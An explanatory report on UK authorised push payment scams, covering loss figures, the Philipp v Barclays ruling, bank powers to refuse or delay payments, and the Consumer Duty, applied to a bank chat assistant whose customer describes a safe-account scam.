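# What a bank's AI assistant must do when a customer is about to be scammed

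## Payment scams and the moments when a bank can step in

In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a criminal deceives a bank customer into sending money by bank transfer. The payment is a "push" because the customer tells her own bank to send the money, whereas in a card purchase the shop's bank requests it. "Authorised" means only that the customer gave the instruction herself, using her own login and device, even though her reasons may be based entirely on a lie.

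UK banks try to stop these payments by showing warnings in their apps and having staff question customers. Some now also offer an assistant, which is software, usually built on a large language model, that talks with customers by text or speech on the bank's behalf. A customer about to pay a scammer may therefore mention the scam to the assistant before any employee learns of it. How the bank can help her then depends on the kind of fraud, how much time is left before the money goes, and what the assistant can do.

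### How an APP scam differs from other payment fraud

In an unauthorised payment, a third party moves the money without the account holder's permission, for instance by using stolen card details or breaking into an online account. Banks defend against this mainly by checking identity with passwords and one-time passcodes. Those checks don't stop an APP scam, because the real customer passes them. Both frauds can begin with the same phone call. The payment is unauthorised if the caller talks a customer into reading out a passcode and then spends from her card himself, but it is an APP scam if he talks her into making a transfer.

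The distinction also affects who bears the loss. Banks refund almost all victims of card fraud, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks and payment firms. Refunds for APP scams became mandatory only in October 2024, and only for certain payments.

Definitions differ slightly. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which oversees the networks that carry bank transfers, describes APP fraud in its *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025) as the work of a fraudster who pretends to be a genuine payee. UK Finance also counts payments that reach the person the customer meant to pay, if the purpose was fraudulent. The wider definition is more useful because it covers fraud without impersonation, such as when a seller advertises a car under his own name and never delivers it.

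UK Finance sorts APP scams into eight types. The table gives its figures for 2025, with the average loss worked out from them.

| Type | What the criminal does | Cases | Losses | Average per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Takes payment for goods or services that never arrive | 175,809 | £118.1m | £670 |
| Investment | Sells a fictitious fund or fake investment, usually promising high returns | 14,893 | £221.5m | £14,900 |
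| Romance | Builds a relationship, often online, then asks for money to solve an invented problem | 6,335 | £39.2m | £6,200 |
| Advance fee | Demands a fee to release a larger sum, or a deposit on something that does not exist | 24,080 | £58.4m | £2,400 |
| Invoice and mandate | Poses as a solicitor, builder or supplier and supplies new account details | 2,305 | £41.3m | £17,900 |
| Bank or police impersonation | Poses as the customer's bank or the police, often telling her to move money to a "safe account" | 6,016 | £55.5m | £9,200 |
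| Other impersonation | Poses as a utility, telecoms company or government department and demands payment | 18,435 | £36.9m | £2,000 |
| CEO | Poses as the head of the victim's organisation and orders an urgent payment | 197 | £5.6m | £28,400 |

In purchase, investment, romance and advance fee scams, the customer usually pays the payee she intended to pay, but that payee is a criminal. UK Finance calls these "malicious payee" scams, and losses from them rose 35% in 2025. In the other types, called "malicious redirection", the customer means to pay someone legitimate or to protect her own money, and a criminal diverts it. Redirection made up more than half of APP losses in 2020 and just under a quarter in 2025.

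UK Finance's explanation for the shift matters for banks because a name check or an on-screen warning may catch a diverted payment, but someone who believes in an investment and trusts the person selling it is likely to go ahead whatever the screen shows.

### Losses and cases

APP losses in the UK rose 19% in 2025, from £484.0 million to £576.4 million, and cases rose 7% to 248,070. Victims got back £354.3 million, or 61%. In the first half of 2026, losses were £316 million, 22% more than a year earlier, and cases rose 25% to 138,345, according to UK Finance figures in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

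Sources disagree on whether the problem is growing. On 1 July 2026 the PSR published an independent assessment of the first year of mandatory refunds, carried out by the consultancy Frontier Economics. It found that the UK's policies had reduced losses by £73 million against a baseline from April to December 2023 (Regulation Tomorrow, *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, 2026). UK Finance (2026) told the press that the discrepancy came from differences in method and warned against relying on transaction dates alone. Its annual report records a loss when a firm confirms the fraud, which for a romance or investment scam can be years after the customer paid. Some of the money in the 2025 total therefore left people's accounts well before 2025.

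UK Finance also counts international transfers, which the refund rules don't cover, but this explains only part of the disagreement. Losses through international payments grew by about £20 million in 2025, while losses through Faster Payments, the UK's near-instant transfer network, grew by about £77 million. Timing and the choice of baseline seem more likely reasons, though the published totals aren't enough to confirm this.

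The figures have a bigger gap for anyone who wants to know whether intervening works. UK Finance reports that banks prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025 but gives no equivalent figure for APP scams, which it counts only when the victim has lost money. The figures leave out customers who read a warning and close the app, or who change their minds during a call with the bank.

### A customer with £8,000 to move

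Suppose a customer asks the assistant in her bank's app to send £8,000 to a new payee. She mentions that "the bank's fraud team" phoned and told her to move her money to a safe account.

This is a safe account scam, in which a caller posing as a bank or the police tells the victim to protect their money by moving it to a "safe" account that the caller controls. Her £8,000 is close to the average loss of £9,200 in bank and police impersonation cases, but victims of these scams make about three payments each on average, so the caller may ask her for more. UK Finance recorded 29,406 cases of this type in 2021 and 6,016 in 2025. It thinks publicity campaigns and warnings during payment are the likely cause of the fall, although it offers no test of that. The average loss roughly doubled over the same period.

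Her case is easy in one respect, because she has repeated the scammer's story to the bank and many victims don't. Scammers often give the victim a cover story to tell the bank if anyone asks, such as that the £8,000 is for a new kitchen or a loan to her brother. Even an honest customer may lie to the bank if she believes this helps the police. Some criminals pose as police officers and recruit the victim into an "undercover operation" against suspect staff at her own branch.

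### From the first call to the emptied account

APP scams start outside the bank. About 66% of cases in 2025 began online and 17% by phone or text, but the phone and text cases involved larger losses on average and made up 28% of the total lost. Callers have often researched their victims beforehand, using data from breaches or earlier scams, so they may know enough to sound like the victim's bank.

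The bank can first step in while the customer is talking to the assistant. She has not yet confirmed a payment, so no deadline for carrying one out has started. The bank has as long as she is willing to stay in the conversation, which may be only a minute or two if a scammer is still on the phone telling her that thieves are draining her savings.

At the payment screen, the bank has only seconds to step in. The customer enters a name, a sort code and an account number, and a service called Confirmation of Payee compares the name with the one on the receiving account. The app may also show a warning or ask her to choose the reason for the payment from a list. A competent scammer prepares her for these checks. He can tell her that the names won't match because the account is new, and which reason to choose.

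Once she confirms, the bank's software decides within moments whether to release the payment or hold it, using signals such as the size of the payment, the age of the payee and the way she is using her phone. Banks have also worked with mobile networks on Scams Signal, which gives them real-time information from the networks and might help when a victim is still on the phone to the scammer. Faster Payments normally delivers a released payment within seconds, but UK law lets the bank delay a payment for up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

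A hold gives staff time to speak to the customer. Staff are rarely present when the payment starts, since customers made 98% of scam payments in 2025 through mobile or internet banking and only 1% in a branch. The conversation might last several minutes, and it can fail if the customer cannot tell the bank's caller from the scammer, because both are strangers who phone and say they work in the fraud team.

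Once a payment has arrived, the sending bank can only try to recall it. It cannot reverse a Faster Payment on its own, so it has to ask the receiving firm to freeze whatever is still in the account. UK Finance members do this through the Best Practice Standards system, a shared platform where one firm can open a case and alert another in real time. The bank has to act quickly because a criminal can move the money through further accounts within minutes. It is hard to say how often recalls succeed because the published figure for money returned to victims combines recovered funds with refunds paid by the bank itself.

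The bank could therefore lose the chance to recover her £8,000 less than a minute after she presses confirm. It can step in more easily before then, and the conversation is the only moment when she tells the bank why she is paying without being asked.

### What different kinds of software can do

How much use the bank can make of that conversation depends on what she is talking to.

The simplest banking chatbot is a scripted menu that offers fixed choices or matches keywords to prepared answers. Her message might trigger the script for adding a payee, because it contains the words "new payee", and the part about the fraud team might trigger nothing. A designer can add a rule for "safe account", but it will miss a customer who writes that the bank wants her savings "somewhere secure until Monday".

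An assistant that can only talk can respond to the customer's message by explaining that a bank never asks customers to move money to a "safe account", asking whether the caller is still on the line, and arranging a hand-off (a transfer of the conversation to a member of staff). It cannot stop the payment, so she can still close the chat and send the £8,000 herself. Unless the bank has connected the two systems, the software that decides whether to hold her payment will use the amount and the payee but not what she has just told the assistant.

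Other assistants can also set up payments. The customer gives the name and the amount, the assistant fills in the details, and she approves the payment. This gives the bank another chance to intervene, because the assistant can decline to prepare the transfer or pass the case to staff first. But an assistant built to complete requests smoothly could also do harm by removing the pauses in which a customer might have had second thoughts, and have the £8,000 ready for approval in one step.

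A payment agent is AI software that a customer has authorised to make payments without approving each one, so the bank may have no final screen on which to warn her.

### The bodies that set and enforce the rules

Four UK bodies would have a say in how the bank treats her.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how banks treat their customers. Its rules include the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

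According to the PSR's *Fraud victims get £243 million back*, the PSR set the refund requirement for APP scams, publishes data on how firms perform and can fine them, as it fined Bank of Ireland UK in February 2026. The government plans to merge the PSR into the FCA. The merger needs an Act of Parliament, and the PSR still had its powers in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Leave MoU Unchanged as Planned PSR Consolidation Awaits Primary Legislation* (2026).

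Pay.UK, a company rather than a regulator, runs Faster Payments and Confirmation of Payee and monitors whether firms follow the refund rules on its network.

The Financial Ombudsman Service settles individual disputes between customers and financial firms, and is free for the customer. If she loses the £8,000 and the bank refuses to refund it, she can complain to the service, and the record of her chat with the assistant is likely to be among the evidence.

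## The bank's duty to pay, and its power to refuse or delay

A bank must promptly carry out a customer's payment instruction if it is clear and valid and she has enough money in her account. This duty comes from the common law, which judges have built up case by case, and it follows from the nature of a bank account. Money in a current account belongs to the bank, which owes the customer the balance and promises to pay it out on her instructions. Lord Leggatt (2023), in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, called the duty strict and wrote that the wisdom of a payment is not the bank's concern.

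That rule alone would require the bank to send the £8,000. In practice, its contract and legislation usually allow it to refuse or delay a payment it suspects, but neither normally obliges it to do so. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Philipp*, which involved a larger version of the scam that the customer with the £8,000 has just described.

### What happened to the Philipps

In February 2018 someone phoned Dr Robin Philipp, claiming to work for the FCA alongside the National Crime Agency. The caller said he was investigating fraud at HSBC and at Tilney, an investment firm where Dr Philipp kept substantial savings. Over several calls he convinced Dr Philipp and his wife Fiona that they had to move their money to "safe accounts".

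A police officer visited the couple on 5 March and warned them that she believed they were the targets of a fraud. The fraudster had persuaded them not to cooperate with her. He could make his calls appear to come from the National Crime Agency's number, and once from the officer's own mobile. On the day of her visit, Dr Philipp had £950,000 moved from Tilney into his wife's account at Barclays.

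The couple went to a branch on 10 March and sent £400,000 to a company's account in the United Arab Emirates. Dr Philipp told the cashier, falsely, that he had dealt with the company before. On 13 March they went back and sent £300,000 to a second company. Barclays phoned Mrs Philipp before each transfer, and each time she confirmed that she had made the request and wanted to go ahead. The customer with the £8,000 would probably also say yes if an assistant asked, "Are you sure?"

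The police contacted Barclays on 16 March and the bank froze the account at once. Three days later Mrs Philipp tried to send another £250,000, and the couple rang the bank's fraud department and made up a story about an urgent contract so that it would lift the block. They accepted that it was a fraud only after the officer's third visit, on 26 March. They had lost £700,000, most of their life savings.

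### The Quincecare duty

Mrs Philipp sued Barclays, arguing that a bank must not carry out an instruction if it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone is defrauding the customer. Her written contract contained no such term, so she relied on a duty that courts had developed from the 1988 case *Barclays Bank v Quincecare*.

In *Quincecare* a bank lent a company money to buy four chemist shops, and the company's chairman, who had authority to give payment orders, stole it. Mr Justice Steyn held that a bank must not carry out an order while it has reasonable grounds to believe that the order is an attempt to misappropriate the company's funds. He saw a conflict between the bank's duty to carry out valid orders promptly and its duty to take reasonable care in doing so. His rule was a compromise between letting banks work efficiently and protecting people from fraud. The bank won the case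 because nothing had given it cause to doubt the chairman.

A High Court judge dismissed Mrs Philipp's claim without a trial, but the Court of Appeal revived it in 2022. Lord Justice Birss accepted that all the earlier cases involved a dishonest agent, someone with authority to operate the account who was stealing from its owner. But he thought that if a bank's duty of care can require it to stop and ask questions when a chairman is stealing from his company, it might also require this when a stranger has tricked the account holder herself. The court held that such a duty was possible in principle and that a trial, with expert evidence on banking practice, should decide whether Barclays had owed one.

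### Why the Supreme Court disagreed

All five Supreme Court judges sided with Barclays. Lord Leggatt, who wrote the judgment, kept the rule in *Quincecare* but rejected the reasoning behind it. A bank's duty of care applies where an instruction leaves the bank something to decide, such as which method of transfer to use or what an ambiguous order means. When the instruction is clear and valid, the bank has nothing to decide, so the duty of care cannot conflict with the duty to pay.

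He also objected to the balancing exercise. A court working out what two parties agreed cannot add a duty just because it would be good policy. Parliament and the regulators can add one, and they were already doing so. The Act requiring the PSR to make refunds compulsory had become law 13 days before the judgment.

Lord Leggatt based the *Quincecare* duty on the law of agency instead. An agent has no authority to steal from the person they act for, so when a chairman orders a payment to steal from his company, the order is not really the company's. A bank can normally rely on the chairman's apparent authority, but it loses that protection if it sees signs of dishonesty that would make a reasonable banker check. The *Quincecare* duty is therefore to find out whether the customer actually gave the instruction.

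Mrs Philipp undoubtedly instructed Barclays to pay. Her lawyers argued that she never "really intended" to pay criminals, and Lord Leggatt replied that an intention produced by a lie is still real. The lie gave her a claim against the fraudster, but her instruction to Barclays was still valid.

The *Quincecare* duty still applies where one person operates an account for another, including some joint accounts, and similar reasoning applies if the bank has reason to believe that a customer lacks the mental capacity to manage her money. An assistant could come across either situation. The duty does not protect a customer who understands what she is doing but has believed a lie, so the customer with the £8,000 could not rely on it.

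### When the bank knows something she does not

The judgment leaves open one possible exception, which may fit her case better than Mrs Philipp's. In *Ryan v Bank of New South Wales*, a 1978 Australian case, the judge held that a bank should not follow an instruction when a reasonable banker would know that the customer would not want it followed if she knew what the bank knows. Lord Leggatt did not decide whether this is the right test, because the court had not heard full argument on it. But he said that a bank may be right to tell the customer and check before paying if it has reliable information, for instance from the police, that her instruction results from fraud and she is unaware of it.

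Mrs Philipp could not benefit from the test because she knew about every warning sign she later relied on, including the size of the payments, their destination and the unfamiliar companies receiving them.

The customer with the £8,000 believes that the bank's fraud team phoned her. The bank knows that it never asks customers to move money to a safe account, and it can check whether anyone on the team called her. She would obviously want to know this before paying, so the common law arguably already requires the bank to tell her, although *Philipp* does not settle this. Even if it does, the bank would only have to tell her and ask again whether she wants to pay, and she could still insist on paying.

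### A right to refuse is not a duty to refuse

Barclays' terms allowed it to disregard an instruction if it reasonably thought the payment was connected to fraud, including where someone was obtaining the money by deception. This term covers APP scams, and it entitled the bank to block the third transfer. But Lord Leggatt pointed out that a right to refuse is obviously different from a duty to refuse. Barclays did not break the contract by not using that right on 10 and 13 March.

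If Barclays had not had a contractual right to refuse payments, Mrs Philipp might have been able to sue it for any loss caused by refusing the third transfer, although the refusal in fact saved her £250,000. A bank that wants its assistant to decline suspicious payments therefore needs a contract term that allows this.

Lord Leggatt accepted that a bank could expressly agree in its contract not to carry out an instruction when it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone has tricked the customer into giving it. If the bank's terms promised that its assistant would stop payments it believed to be scams, the customer could hold the bank to that promise. Most terms only give the bank an option to stop such payments, and a court would read them as it did in *Philipp*. The Financial Ombudsman Service reads such terms together with the Consumer Duty and may expect more of the bank.

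### The claim about getting the money back

The part of Mrs Philipp's case that survived was her argument that Barclays should have tried to recall the money sooner. She told the bank about the fraud on 27 March 2018, but it did not attempt a recall until 31 May or later, and the attempt failed.

Lord Leggatt rejected this for the period before 27 March, when she still wanted the payments to stand and was trying to make another. He thought it arguable that, after that date, staff should have asked whether she wanted the bank to try to recover the money, since she would surely have said yes. He thought the chance of recovering anything was slim, but allowed the claim to continue.

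Lawyers now call this possible obligation the retrieval duty. Victims soon tried to extend it to the receiving bank. After falling for an APP scam, CCP Graduate School sued both its own bank, NatWest, and Santander, which held the account that received the money. One Essex Court's *First Quincecare case post-Philipp focuses on banks’ retrieval duty* describes the dispute as the first to test what remained of the duty after *Philipp*. In 2024 a High Court master, a judge who handles the early stages of a case, ruled out the *Quincecare* claim against NatWest but let the retrieval claim against Santander go ahead. LexisNexis' *APP fraud* (2024) called this only a modest step. According to EMM Legal's *The Banks Strike Back*, the case was one of three that year in which banks failed to get claims struck out.

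Santander appealed, and Mrs Justice Eady held in *Santander UK Plc v CCP Graduate School Limited* (2025) that a receiving bank does not owe a retrieval duty to a victim who is not its customer. 3VB, the barristers' chambers that represented Santander, reports the ruling in *Santander secures landmark APP fraud victory*. According to Gatehouse Chambers' *No tortious duty of retrieval owed by the receiving bank* (2025), the master should have struck out the claim, which rested on a misreading of *Philipp*.

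Claims against the victim's own bank have a firmer basis, because her contract with it includes a duty of reasonable care. Mondaq's *High Court finds retrieval duty arguable against sending bank* summarises a later decision in which the High Court again treated it as arguable that a sending bank must ask the customer for instructions on recovering the money once it learns of the fraud. "Arguable" means that the claim can go to trial, and neither this decision nor *Philipp* established that the duty exists.

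If the customer comes back an hour after paying and types "I think that call was a scam", the assistant should ask whether she wants the bank to try to recover the £8,000, then pass her answer to staff immediately. A delay like Barclays' two-month gap gives a customer an arguable claim.

### Refusing a payment under regulation 82

Legislation also limits when a bank can refuse a payment. Under regulation 82 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017), a bank may not refuse an authorised payment if the customer has met all the conditions in her contract, unless making the payment would be unlawful. A bank that suspects a scam can therefore refuse an otherwise lawful £8,000 payment only if the contract allows it to, as a fraud term like Barclays' does.

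If the bank refuses a payment order, it must tell the customer at the earliest opportunity. It must also give its reasons if possible and, where these concern facts, explain how she can correct any mistake. The bank can withhold this information only where giving it would be unlawful. A refused order legally counts as never received, so the deadlines for making the payment no longer apply.

If the bank is refusing the payment, an assistant that replies only "I can't help with that payment" would not meet this requirement. It would need to tell the customer that the bank has refused to send the £8,000 because it believes the caller was a scammer, and how she can challenge the decision if the bank has misunderstood. If the assistant only declines to fill in the payment form, and she can still use the ordinary payment screen, the bank has not yet refused an order.

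### The power to delay

Often the bank will suspect a scam but not know enough to refuse the payment. Regulation 86 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* normally leaves little time to investigate, because the money must reach the receiving firm by the end of the business day after the bank receives the order. Since 30 October 2024, *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* have let the bank hold a suspected scam payment until the end of the fourth business day after it received the order.

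The power covers sterling payments within the UK that the customer has authorised and the payee did not initiate. It does not cover card purchases or international transfers, so it would not have covered the Philipps' payments to the Emirates.

To delay a payment, the bank must, by the end of the next business day, have established "reasonable grounds to suspect" that the customer placed the order because of someone else's fraud or dishonesty. The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) interprets this as more than speculation but less than knowledge. The suspicion needs an objective basis in fact. An unusual payment is a reason to ask questions, and the answers may provide those grounds. The payment alone is not necessarily suspicious, because even customers with steady habits sometimes do something unusual.

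The bank can use the extra time only to contact the customer, or others such as the police or the receiving firm, and work out whether to pay. Once it has established that it should pay, it must do so, and the FCA warns against a policy of waiting until the fourth day. Staff may also use the conversation to talk the customer out of paying by another route, because someone who trusts the scammer may respond to a refusal by sending the money from an account elsewhere.

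The bank must tell the customer that it has delayed her payment, why, and what it needs from her to decide whether to make it. It must do this as soon as possible, and no later than the end of the next business day. The FCA expects the explanation to include the grounds for suspicion, in enough detail for her to understand the risk. The main exceptions are when telling her would be unlawful and when the bank comes to suspect that she is part of the fraud. An assistant could deliver the notice if she has agreed to receive notices that way, but the FCA thinks a bank will probably also need staff she can speak to in real time.

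HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) states that firms have no obligation to use this power. The Treasury hoped that extra time would help staff "break the spell" of the fraudster, but it expected firms to delay payments only when they gained from doing so. The 2024 change therefore gives the bank a right to delay a payment, in addition to its contractual right to refuse one, but does not by itself create a duty to hold the £8,000.

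### What a delay can cost the bank

A bank that uses the power properly must still cover any charges and interest the customer has to pay because of the delay, whether or not it eventually makes the payment. If the £8,000 had been a genuine credit card repayment, the bank would have to cover the card company's late fee and interest. The FCA and the Treasury both confirm that the bank's liability is limited to charges and interest, so it would not cover profit she missed on an investment.

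A delay is wrongful if the bank had no reasonable grounds for it, or if the bank holds the money past the normal deadline without meeting the other conditions. The bank then loses the protection of the 2024 rules and is liable as it would be for any other late payment. Under regulation 91 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, it is responsible to the customer for carrying out the payment correctly and must refund a payment it failed to make. Regulation 94 also makes the bank liable for charges and interest. She might also have a claim for breach of contract, which could cover wider losses.

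For most personal payments, these sums are small compared with an £8,000 loss. A mistake may harm the customer more than the bank, for instance if a hold on her deposit makes her lose the house she is buying.

### A timeline for the £8,000

The time limits run from when the bank receives the payment order. Suppose she mentions the caller to the assistant at 2pm on Thursday 10 December 2026, confirms the payment in the app five minutes later, and the bank holds it. If the bank's business days are Monday to Friday, the dates are as follows.

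| When | What the law allows or requires |
|---|---|
| Thursday 10 December, 2pm | She is still only chatting. The bank has no order to carry out, and no deadline is running. |
| Thursday 10 December, 2.05pm | The bank receives the order, and the time limits start. |
| Friday 11 December, end of day | The normal deadline for the money to arrive. To hold it longer, the bank must by now have established its grounds and told her about the delay. |
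| Monday 14 and Tuesday 15 December | The bank may continue the hold only while it still needs time to make enquiries. |
| Wednesday 16 December, end of day | The last lawful moment of the hold. By now the bank must have paid the receiving firm or told her that it refuses. |

The Treasury describes the extension as up to a further 72 hours, but the limit is set in business days, so the weekend here extends it to five calendar days beyond the normal deadline. The dates can vary between banks, because *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* define a business day as one on which the particular bank is open for the business needed to make the payment. A bank that counted weekends as business days would have to end the hold on Monday 14 December. If she confirmed after the bank's cut-off on Thursday evening, the order would count as received on Friday and the last day would be Thursday 17 December.

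The regulations define a payment order as any instruction from a customer asking her bank to make a payment, so a message to the assistant could start the time limits if the bank lets her authorise payments that way. If she has to approve the payment on a separate screen, the order most naturally dates from that approval.

By Wednesday the bank may have failed to reach her, or she may have insisted that the caller was genuine. Firms asked the FCA what to do if they were still suspicious at the end of a hold but had learned nothing new. The FCA replied that a delay does not change the conditions for refusing a payment. When the hold ends, the bank must either pay or rely on its contractual right to refuse. Her original message gives it good reason to refuse.

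### Which sentences are enough

The FCA's draft guidance listed risk factors that might justify a delay. Firms objected that scams would change and that a list would lead them to delay any payment that matched it, so the FCA removed the list. Because there is no official list of suspicious sentences, the table applies the FCA's general test to things the customer might type.

| What she types | Reasonable grounds to suspect? | Why |
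|---|---|---|
| "Your fraud team rang and told me to move my money to a safe account." | Yes | She reports a specific instruction, and the bank knows that its staff do not give it. |
| "He said if you ask, I should say it's for a kitchen." | Yes | Someone has coached her to mislead her bank, which is hard to explain innocently. |
| "The bank wants my savings somewhere secure until Monday." | Probably, after a question | She might mean a savings account. Asking who told her this should settle it. |
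| "Please hurry, it has to go today." | No | Plenty of honest payments are urgent. The assistant should ask why. |
| "It's £8,000 for a new kitchen." | No | The payment may be unusual for her, but people do buy kitchens. Evidence that she is on the phone to a scammer could change the answer. |

The first sentence is enough, even without proof that the caller was a criminal. The bank should still check whether its fraud team called her, but it can hold the payment while it checks.

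### What the assistant must pass on

An assistant that cannot hold a payment must pass on what the customer said to the staff or software that can. The bank can hold a payment only if it has *established* grounds for suspicion. Without the customer's words, its payment software may have only the fact that the payment is unusual, and under the FCA's test an unusual payment may not be suspicious. Whether the law treats information held by software as the bank's knowledge is a separate question.

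The bank legally has until Friday night to establish its grounds, but a Faster Payment could be gone by 2.06pm on Thursday. The assistant should therefore raise the alert at 2pm, when she mentions the call, without waiting for her to confirm anything. The alert should apply to her whole account, since she may close the chat and pay through the ordinary screen or send a different amount. It should contain:

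- her exact words and when she typed them, because the bank must explain its grounds to her and the FCA expects it to record them
- the amount and the payee's details, if she has given them
- whether the caller is still on the line, and whether he has told her what to say to the bank
- any sign that she is vulnerable, which the FCA also expects the bank to record for a delayed payment
- what the assistant told her about the scam and how she responded.

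A score such as "scam risk: high" might be enough for software to stop the payment, but the employee who phones her would have no reasons to give. If staff can see her own words, they can start with the call she described and explain that the bank did not make it.

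## The Consumer Duty and foreseeable harm from scams

After the Supreme Court's judgment in *Philipp*, a bank that suspects a scam usually has a right to stop the payment but no common law duty to do so. The Consumer Duty, which came into force on 31 July 2023, goes further and requires a bank to avoid causing foreseeable harm to its customers. The FCA lists scams as an example of such harm, and the example applies closely to a customer who has just told her bank's assistant about a safe account.

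### How the Duty is built

The FCA's *FG22/5 Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty* (2022) sets out the Duty's three layers. The broadest, Principle 12, requires a firm to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". For these customers, it replaces two older principles about treating people fairly and communicating clearly. The FCA considers it a higher standard because a firm has to look at what happens to its customers and act if the results are poor.

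To do this, a firm must follow three cross-cutting rules: act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and enable and support customers to pursue their financial objectives. Four "outcomes" set more detailed rules on products and services, price and value, consumer understanding, and consumer support. The understanding and support rules matter most for an assistant. But a bank cannot treat the outcomes as a complete checklist, because the cross-cutting rules also apply to conduct that the outcomes do not mention.

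The standard throughout the Duty is what one could reasonably expect of a prudent firm in the same business with the same kind of customers. The FCA looks at what the firm knew at the time, or could reasonably be expected to have known. This helps with whether a bank "knows" what a customer has told only its software, which the rules on delaying payments leave open. A bank that invites customers to discuss payments with an assistant could reasonably be expected to know what they type, so it would probably have little excuse under the Duty for failing to pass that on to its fraud team.

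The Duty protects consumers, very small businesses and small charities, and it applies to individual conversations as well as to strategy. Under the FCA's guidance, the Duty does not cover a company that only provides IT systems, because such a company has too little influence over customers. A bank that buys its assistant from a technology company therefore remains responsible for how the assistant treats customers.

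### The FCA's scam example

PRIN 2A.2.8R in the FCA's Handbook requires a firm to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. The FCA accepts that a firm can cause harm through inaction, so the rule can apply to a bank even when it is a scammer who deceives the customer. Paragraph 5.23 of the FCA's guidance gives the example of customers who fall victim to scams because a firm had inadequate systems to detect or prevent them, or inadequate processes to design, test, tailor and monitor its scam warnings.

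Under this example, the bank is answerable only for scams that succeed because of a weakness in its own systems or warnings. The example is guidance, and the FCA calls its examples illustrative. Still, a bank would struggle to argue that a safe account scam was unforeseeable, because the industry has publicised the trick for years.

For an assistant, detection means recognising a scam from what the customer writes. If a customer types that the fraud team told her to move her money and the assistant responds by asking for the sort code, the bank will struggle to show that its systems are adequate. The FCA sets no minimum detection rate but compares a bank with a prudent firm in the same business, so the standard will probably rise as other banks' assistants improve.

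To prevent a scam, the bank must act on what the assistant detects, so the assistant must be able to alert staff or the software that puts payments on hold.

The rest of the example concerns the warnings themselves.

| Process | What it asks of a bank with an assistant | For the £8,000 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Decide in advance what the assistant should tell customers about each common scam | The warning states that the bank never asks customers to move money to a safe account |
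| Test | Try the warnings on people before launch, and check that they understand and act on them | Testers include people who argue that the caller knew their recent transactions |
| Tailor | Fit the warning to the scam and to the customer | The assistant explains impersonation, and leaves out fake investments |
| Monitor | Find out after launch whether customers who saw a warning paid anyway, and change warnings that fail | The bank checks whether she later paid through the ordinary payment screen |

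Warnings are harder to test in an assistant than in an ordinary app. A bank can try a fixed warning on a few hundred people and know that every later customer will see the same words. An assistant built on a language model may phrase its warning differently each time, and may soften it if the customer pushes back. The bank therefore has to test whole conversations, and test them again whenever it or its supplier changes the model. It could make this easier by fixing the wording of the most important sentence and letting the model write the rest.

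### Reaching a person by chat

The consumer support rules, in PRIN 2A.6, require support that meets customers' needs without unreasonable barriers. They also require appropriate friction, meaning steps that slow customers down enough to reduce the risk of harm and let them consider their options. The FCA calls harmful obstacles "sludge" and useful ones "positive friction". Its example of positive friction is an online service that makes customers watch a video about the risks before they buy a complex investment.

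An extra step added by an assistant could protect a customer or harm her. Asking "Who asked you to move this money?" delays a payment that would hurt her and gives her a reason to think. But if she says "I've been scammed" and has to go through five menus to reach the fraud team, she waits longer for the help she needs.

The BBC's *‘I lost £165k to fraud in an hour’* describes how much a delay of this kind can cost. In February 2024 a scammer phoned a Revolut business customer called Jack, claimed to work for Revolut, and told him that shared Wi-Fi might have compromised his account. The scammer tricked Jack into giving away enough information for the criminals to put the account on their own device. Jack also read out security codes, not realising that this approved three new payees. The criminals then made 137 payments within an hour.

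When Jack realised what was happening, he found no dedicated helpline, only a chat function deep in the app. He wrote that he had been scammed and asked Revolut to freeze his account. It took him 23 minutes to reach the department that could do this, and in that time another £67,000 left his account, out of £165,000 in total. Revolut told the BBC that it had "robust controls", but would not comment on the case while the Financial Ombudsman Service was considering it.

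This was an account takeover, not an APP scam, because the criminals operated the account themselves. But the same wait would be just as damaging for someone who had made a transfer herself and wanted to stop the next one. Money left Jack's account at about £2,900 a minute while he waited, and at that rate £8,000 would be gone in less than three minutes. The BBC does not say whether software or staff answered the chat, and it reports no finding that Revolut breached the Duty.

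The Duty sets no maximum waiting time, but the FCA asks firms to consider whether they do things faster, or to a higher standard, when the firm benefits than when the customer does. A bank whose assistant can arrange a loan in two minutes would find it difficult to defend a 23-minute wait for the fraud team.

An assistant could shorten the wait, because it can recognise a message like Jack's immediately, at any hour, and send it straight to the right team. If no one is available, it could freeze the account itself, provided the bank has given it that ability.

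The Duty also does not prescribe a channel, so a bank may offer chat first, but it must still meet the needs of customers who cannot use chat or do not trust it. In March 2026 the FCA published a review of how firms help customers understand them, based partly on a survey of 38 firms. According to Forvis Mazars' *FCA consumer understanding*, the review took account of earlier research in which people reported losing their preferred channels. Financial Institutions News lists limited "assisted channels" among the weaknesses the review found. A bank that replaced its phone line with an assistant would add to that problem unless the assistant could quickly connect customers to staff.

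### Checking that she has understood

The consumer understanding rules in PRIN 2A.5 require a firm's communications to meet customers' information needs, be likely to be understood, and equip customers to make effective, timely and properly informed decisions. An accurate warning can fail this test if it appears after the customer has confirmed the payment, or if it says only "beware of fraud" and she does not connect it with a caller she believes is protecting her from fraud.

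When a firm deals with a customer one to one, it must also, where appropriate, adapt to her needs and ask whether she understands. A chat with an assistant seems to count as one-to-one contact, although the FCA wrote the rules before banks had assistants of this kind. A customer who trusts the caller will readily say yes, as Mrs Philipp did, so an assistant would learn more by asking what she will do if he rings back.

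The requirement of good faith also affects how the assistant words its questions. The FCA objects to apps that manipulate customers' choices through harmful leading questions. "You're happy that this is genuine, aren't you?" is a leading question, and the answer would give the bank a useful record without helping the customer.

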